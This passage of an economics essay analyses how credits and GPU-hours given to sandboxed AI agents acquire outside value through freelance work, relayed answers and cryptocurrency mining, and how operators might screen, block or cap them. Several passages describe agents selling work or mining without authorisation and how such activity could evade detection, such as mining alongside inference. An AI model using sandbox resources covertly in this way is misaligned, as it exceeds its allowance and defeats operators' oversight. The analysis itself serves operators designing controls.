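Imported goods can also limit what a credit is worth. If an agent can get the same program from outside for $22, including the cost of bringing it in, it won't write the program itself if the credits needed are worth more than $0.55 each. This limit is looser than the floor, because agents also need credits for work that nobody outside can do, such as analysing private data. Economists similarly argue that trade in goods can bring wages in two countries closer together even if no worker crosses the border.

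### How cheap credits lower prices outside

As agents sell more work outside the sandbox, the price of that work falls. Suppose the operator sells credits to agents, and each extra coding job the agents sell per week lowers the outside price by one cent. The agents will increase their weekly sales until the price of a job only just covers the cost of the credits it uses.

| Price of a credit inside | Jobs agents sell per week | Price of a job outside |
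|---|---|---|
| $0.45 | 0 | $20 |
| $0.36 | 400 | $16 |
| $0.27 | 800 | $12 |

Human programmers who do the same jobs now earn $12 instead of $20, although they have never dealt with the sandbox. When the operator cut the price of credits by a quarter, from $0.36 to $0.27, the price of a job also fell by a quarter.

Other costs weaken this link. If a person has to check each job, at a cost of $4.50, cutting the price of credits by a third, from $0.27 to $0.18, lowers the price of a job by only 24%, from $17 to $13.

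Outside prices affect the value of credits in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that earnings on one network fell to $1.23 a day as the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 77%. If a sandbox agent sold similar work, its credits would be worth less, even if the operator had changed nothing.

### What agents can earn from freelance work

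OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) contains over 1,400 programming tasks from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total, or an average of about $700 each. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), the leading models of the time failed most of them.

Coding agents have improved a lot since then. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Rails, a popular framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, for a total of $75, or $1.29 per success. The tasks have no market price and may be much smaller than the ones from Upwork. But if clients paid even $10 each, a dollar of inference would return about $7 after a 10% selling loss. This margin shouldn't last, because anyone with an account could do the same work, and the price would fall towards the break-even price of $1.43.

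Agents do worse at other freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests them on 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture and animation. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, averaging $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores for three later models. Anthropic has since updated Fable, so the current best score is probably higher.

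The table combines these scores with the average project price and the most the testers let each model spend on a project. It assumes that clients pay in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

| Model | Acceptable projects | Average revenue per attempt | Spending limit | Revenue per $1 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $1.00 |
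| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | $0.63 |

The last column understates the return on actual spending, because the testers set the limits high enough that most projects wouldn't reach them. However, the calculation leaves out selling costs, and the projects that agents completed well may have been worth less than average.

An agent that knew in advance which projects it could do would earn far more. Fable 5 would earn about $600 from each success and spend at most $150 on it, or at least $4 for every dollar spent. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. The automated judge it built accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. Even if the judge found every good project, about two-thirds of what it approved would be unacceptable. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom,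 but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

A seller would therefore probably need a person to check the work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the professionals worked over 6,000 hours in total, which implies pay of roughly $24 an hour. If checking took half an hour at that rate, Fable 5's revenue per dollar of its limit would fall from 63 to 55 cents.

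Real freelancers also have to find clients and work out what those clients want. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so the scores probably overstate what an agent could earn alone.

Someone who pays the official price for inference would have little reason to pursue these returns. They are much more attractive to someone who pays a relay 25 cents for a dollar's worth of usable inference, or who has free credits to use up. Agents with cheap credits would probably enter these markets first, and their costs would determine how far outside prices fell.

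### GitHub's rewrite, and who keeps the proceeds

Companies can also profit from inference without selling the result. In 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company, used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), the agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000 in tokens, which is about 15 cents a line.

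GitHub promoted this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović says that is true only in a narrow sense, because the engineer's colleagues built some of the connecting software and reviewed the work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review.

The time GitHub's staff spent affects the return on the tokens. Suppose the new software was worth $500,000 to GitHub and the staff's time cost $200,000. After subtracting that cost, each dollar of tokens produced $2.50 of value. Ignoring it would raise the figure to $4.17. The price a human team would have charged is also a poor measure of the benefit, because GitHub probably wouldn't have paid it. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub 2026), written by the engineer who led the project,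 describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

The tokens were valuable to GitHub because GitHub owned the result. An engineer who used the company's tokens but had no share in the software would gain nothing directly by using more of them. In the coding example, a holder who keeps 30% of the proceeds would value a credit at $0.135 instead of $0.45. That holder has a stronger reason to take on private jobs and hide them.

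The price link remains even when the proceeds go to an agent's user, because the user then has a reason to seek profitable work and can instruct the agent to do it. To remove that reason, the operator would have to take the proceeds itself or forbid outside work, and then detect users who broke the rule.

### Whether the output may leave

The human checks that Tomašev and colleagues recommend would slow sales to outsiders, but a reviewer looking for malicious code has no reason to reject a well-written accounting program. To stop unauthorised sales, the reviewer would also need to know who ordered the program and who would pay for it. Answers sold through a relay would be even harder to stop, because they may look like ordinary conversation.

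Screening reduces the value of a credit. If a review costs the seller $3 per coding job, a credit is worth $0.375 instead of $0.45. If the operator limits each agent to ten jobs a week, the agent can use 400 credits a week on coding, and any further credits are worth only what the next best output brings in.

### Mining, an output that needs no customer

An agent that controls a chip can also mine coins, which requires no client and no one to judge the quality of the work. Computers on the network compete at a calculation and earn new coins roughly in proportion to how much computing each contributes. Inference credits can't be used for mining, so mining gives only GPU-hours a value outside the sandbox.

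Bitcoin mining needs specialised machines, but mining Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in late April 2026, suits AI chips. Mining it involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which is also most of the work in running an AI model. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reports that most of the miners rented their chips.

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimated that an H100 could mine 2.15 Pearl coins an hour. At 76 cents a coin, those were worth $1.63, while the cheapest rentals cost $1.50 an hour. But few people can rent at the lowest price. At the hourly price of $2.82 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a miner would have lost 42% of the rent.

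Basu's own test earned much less than the estimates would predict. It used RTX 3090 cards, which are cheaper gaming chips, and cost about $5.70 in rent. The mining pool paid out 1.25 coins, worth 95 cents, but at Basu's estimated yield the same rent would have produced at least five coins. Delayed payments from the pool might explain part of the gap.

Mining revenue also falls quickly as more people join, because miners split roughly the same number of new coins. If agents in a sandbox added 10% to Pearl's total computing, every miner would earn about 9% less at the same coin price. Tom's Hardware put the daily revenue of an RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, at $33.80 early in the rush and $17.19 soon afterwards. MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* put it at $6.91 by June. It also compares mining with renting the card out for AI work, and MiningBoard gives the same comparison for the H100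 in August.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Profit from mining Pearl, per hour | Profit from AI rental, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | RTX 5090 | $0.24 | $0.52 |
| August | H100 | $0.36 | $0.88 |

These profits are after electricity costs. A miner who had to rent an H100 at August's market price of about $2.69 an hour would have lost most of the money. But an agent whose operator gave it free GPU-hours that it couldn't resell would have gained by mining with any hours it didn't need.

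Pearl also shows a production link in a real market, where researchers who had no interest in Pearl paid more for computing because other people could turn it into coins. In the two weeks after the main mining software came out in May, rents for budget chips on the rental site Vast.ai rose 38%, and the share of these chips in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for H100 and H200 chips, which fewer miners used, rose about 15%. Basu attributes the 23-point difference to mining. The true effect may have been larger, since some miners did use H100s, but demand for the two groups could also have been growing at different rates for other reasons.

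A chip can sometimes produce coins and useful output at once. The cloud company Together AI priced one model more than 25% below its usual rate because it expected to earn Pearl coins from the same calculations. In that case, the price of the coin directly affected the price of inference. Most miners didn't do useful work. Basu estimates that doing it would have cut their mining output by 10% to 30%.

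An operator could look for mining by monitoring how agents use their chips. In Basu's tests, mining kept the processor almost fully busy but used less than 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas a large language model would need 16 to 40. An agent that mined while also doing inference would be harder to catch.

### Does blocking one output only move trade to the next?

The formula suggests that blocking a single output often achieves little. If the operator stops coding jobs from leaving, a credit's value falls only from $0.45 to $0.36, the amount it can earn through translation. To lower the value further, the operator has to block translation too, then the third most valuable output, and each new ban stops some legitimate work.

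Bitcoin miners are an example of owners moving to a better-paid output. Ansari (2026) reported in February that listed mining companies were gradually shifting capacity to AI and other high-performance computing as the bitcoin price came under pressure. Core Scientific plans to leave bitcoin mining completely by 31 December, and CleanSpark has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). The specialised mining machines can't run AI models, but the companies can reuse their sites and power connections. Prices drove these moves without any ban, but a ban on the best-paid output would give owners the same reason to look for another.

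But the next best output may earn far less. In late May, MiningBoard's *Nvidia RTX 5090* put the card's average income from the other uses it tracked at $2.22 a day, about an eighth of the $17.19 it could earn from Pearl. If an operator had blocked Pearl and agents could not rent the card to outsiders, the card would have lost most of its outside value.

If thousands of agents switched from coding to a good substitute such as translation, the price of translation would fall, and a credit might be worth $0.25 instead of $0.36. Switching also takes effort, because a seller with a good reputation among coding clients has to build a new one among translation clients. Some companies will obey the spirit of a ban and not look for a substitute.

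Blocking one kind of work has more effect when it pays far more than the alternatives than when several kinds pay about the same. Coding, translation and data analysis probably pay about the same, since a general-purpose model can do all of them and their buyers are easy to reach online. An operator deciding whether to block coding should therefore estimate what agents would earn from the next best work, including the fall in its price when they all start doing it.

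Blocking one output could also move the harm to a smaller market. Credits spent on 10,000 coding jobs a week might barely affect the price of software, but the same credits spent on translating between two uncommon languages might put most human translators of that language pair out of work.

To avoid this, the operator could limit the number of credits it issues. If it issues a million credits a month, agents can sell at most 25,000 coding jobs that use 40 credits each, and any credits they spend on translation leave fewer for code. The operator wouldn't need to know what agents were selling. But agents need the same credits for their work inside the sandbox, so a limit tight enough to protect a small outside market might leave too few for that work.
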